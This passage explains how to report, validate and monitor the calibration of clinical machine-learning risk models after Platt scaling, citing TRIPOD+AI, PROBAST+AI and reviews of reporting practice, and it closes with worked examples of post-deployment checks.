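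The tailored calculation is reliable only if its inputs are right. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, the study of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, used it to arrive at 330 patients with 33 events, a sixth of the events the old rule requires. The team entered an event rate of 9.7% but a distribution of predictions with an average risk of about 46%, and Riley and colleagues say the two must match. If the predictions were recentred on 9.7%, the study's 443 patients would give an interval of roughly 0.5 on either side of the estimated slope, too wide to confirm that the slope was close to 1.

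### What authors should report

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items, and several of them apply directly to a model with Platt scaling. Collins and colleagues ask authors to:

- justify the sample size, separately for development and evaluation
- name every measure and plot used to assess performance, including calibration
- say why and how they balanced the classes, if they did, and how they recalibrated the model afterwards
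- describe any recalibration that followed the evaluation, give the updated model and report its performance
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

To report a model updated with a sigmoid, a study must publish the slope and intercept and state whether the input was a probability or its log-odds. Several of the clinical studies of Platt scaling don't report which input they used, so nobody else can reproduce their corrected risks.

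The checklist covers only what authors report. Reviewers can judge quality and the risk of bias with a companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025).

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures and warn against 15 of them, including accuracy and F1. They recommend that every validation study report the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with its decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The last plot is useful after Platt scaling because it shows whether any patients still have predictions near the threshold. In the Iranian typhoid study, it would have shown that no calibrated risk came near 50%.

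Many published studies of clinical risk models don't report calibration. Magouliotis and colleagues tabulated six machine-learning models for cardiac surgery. All six studies reported the AUC, but only two reported calibration, two reported decision curves and one tested its model at other hospitals. The reviewers picked the six to show a range of practice, so the proportion reporting calibration, one third, is not an estimate for the whole field. It is higher than the 9 of 45 found in the review of sepsis models, and Van Calster and colleagues cite several systematic reviews in which authors assessed calibration far less often than discrimination. One of the cardiac studies without a calibration result had 165,640 patients, so lack of data doesn't explain the omission there.

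### Checking again after deployment

A good validation result may not hold once patients or their care change. The covid-19 model had a calibration slope of 0.96 (0.91 to 1.01) and an intercept of 0 in 8,239 patients from London, but Riley and colleagues still called for a new validation after vaccines and other treatments had arrived. Surgical societies periodically recalibrate or re-estimate their risk scores, and Magouliotis and colleagues want the same done for machine-learning models.

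A hospital can frequently repeat the simplest check, which compares the observed number of events with the number predicted. Suppose the model predicts 100 events among 1,000 patients each quarter, and staff investigate whenever the observed count falls outside 82 to 118. If the model stays calibrated, this gives a false alarm about once in five years. If patients' true log-odds rise 0.25 above the predictions, which turns a 10% risk into 12.5%, the count will fall outside the range in about two quarters out of three. Estimating the calibration slope and curve takes more patients, so it makes sense to review them once a year or less often. Each check must also wait for outcomes. Deaths within 30 days are known after a month, but nobody can fully check a ten-year risk until ten years have passed.

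Treatment complicates these checks because a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and the treatment prevents one event in five. Patients whose untreated risk is correctly predicted as 12% will then have the event 9.6% of the time. A sigmoid refitted to these outcomes would lower their predictions below the threshold, and the next patients like them would go untreated. Collins and colleagues ask authors to describe the treatments patients received and how the analysis dealt with them. A hospital that monitors its own model needs the same records to distinguish a model that overestimates risk from a treatment that works.
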